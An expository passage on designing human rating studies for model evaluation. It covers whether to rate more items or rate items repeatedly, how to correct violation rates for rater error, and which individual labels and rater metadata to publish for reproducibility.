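When the number of ratings is fixed, rating an item a second time means rating one fewer new item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated this choice using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages by professional translators. They drew many small studies from the data and checked how often a repeated study ranked the translation systems in the same order. Rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. They also recommend that one rater judge all the systems' outputs for the same input, and that raters share the work equally. They caution that other tasks may have different sources of noise.

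Studies of opinions give different results. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated ratings and found that extra ratings per item helped more when the metric was the distance between a model's scores and people's, while extra items helped more when the metric was the number of items each model won.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings, including safety ratings from 123 people who each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. They tested how many ratings it takes to distinguish a simulated model that answers like the raters from one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. Comparing the full spread of ratings took 1,000 ratings, with 100 on each of ten conversations. Comparing only the majority labels took 5,000, with 40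 per conversation. On a dataset of toxic comments, one rating per comment was enough for the majority-label comparison.

A laboratory that wants to know how opinion divides therefore needs many raters on each item, since disagreement is then part of the result. For a violation rate or a comparison between models, it usually needs more items. Suppose that 20% of transcripts contain a violation, that raters are right 90% of the time with independent errors, and that the laboratory can pay for 1,200 ratings:

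| Use of the ratings | Transcripts | Average reported rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating each | 1,200 | 26.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Majority of three | 400 | 21.7% | ±4.0 points |

Single ratings give the smaller margin but a larger bias. In a comparison between two models the bias is much less important, because it raises both rates, and a majority vote would need about 1.9 times as many ratings to detect the same difference. For a single model's rate, the laboratory has to correct the bias, and for that it must know how often its raters are wrong. A mixed plan provides this information:

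1. Raters give 900 transcripts one rating each. They receive them in separate random orders, with an equal share of every model's transcripts.
2. Different raters label a random 200 of these again, blind.
3. An adjudicator reads the transcripts on which the two labels differ, about 36 at this error rate.
4. The remaining 64 ratings go to gold items, spread over the whole project.

The 200 pairs would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.53, with an interval from roughly 0.39 to 0.67. If errors are independent and equally common in both directions, raw agreement of 82% implies an error rate of 10%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the measured rate from 26% to 20%. The corrected rate has a margin of about ±4.4 points, which is no narrower than the majority vote's, but it avoids the bias that majority voting leaves. The gold items can be used to check whether errors are independent, but 64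 items are enough to detect only a large violation.

This plan suits an ordinary test of a model. A team that builds a benchmark, where every label has to be right, should spend more on second ratings and adjudication. If violations are very rare, the second ratings should cover all flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest, and the analysis should weight each group by the number of transcripts it represents.

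### What to publish

Once a laboratory has merged its labels, others cannot recover the individual ones. Pandita and colleagues note that datasets commonly combine three to five ratings into one before release, and that most lack a persistent identifier for each rater. Without identifiers, analysts have to treat every rating as coming from a different person, which makes results look more certain than they are. On the 350 safety conversations, the same comparison with 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.019 when analysts ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it.

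A laboratory that wants others to be able to check its results should release:

- Every individual label, including those that a vote or an adjudicator overruled, with a code in place of each rater's name.
- The time of each label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues released for their tweets, and the order in which the rater saw the items.
- Agreement calculated before any discussion or adjudication, from blind ratings only.
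- What was on the rater's screen, in particular any earlier label or machine suggestion.
- The adjudicators' rulings and reasons, as a separate column.

Replacing raters' names with codes doesn't fully protect their identities. If a project matches raters to attacks by race, gender or disability, a few of these labels may be enough to identify someone in a small group. The laboratory may therefore have to merge or omit some categories.

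*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* releases all seven sets of labels and the agreement between every pair of raters. The professional team worked for a fixed fee, under a published promise that nobody would adjust its labels to match a model's. The non-expert, who was the first author of the submission under test, had a kappa of 0.17 or lower with every other rater. The non-expert and the professional team each called 33 of the 90 items "answered", but the non-expert called only nine "not addressed", while the team called 24. A single merged label for each item would have hidden this difference.
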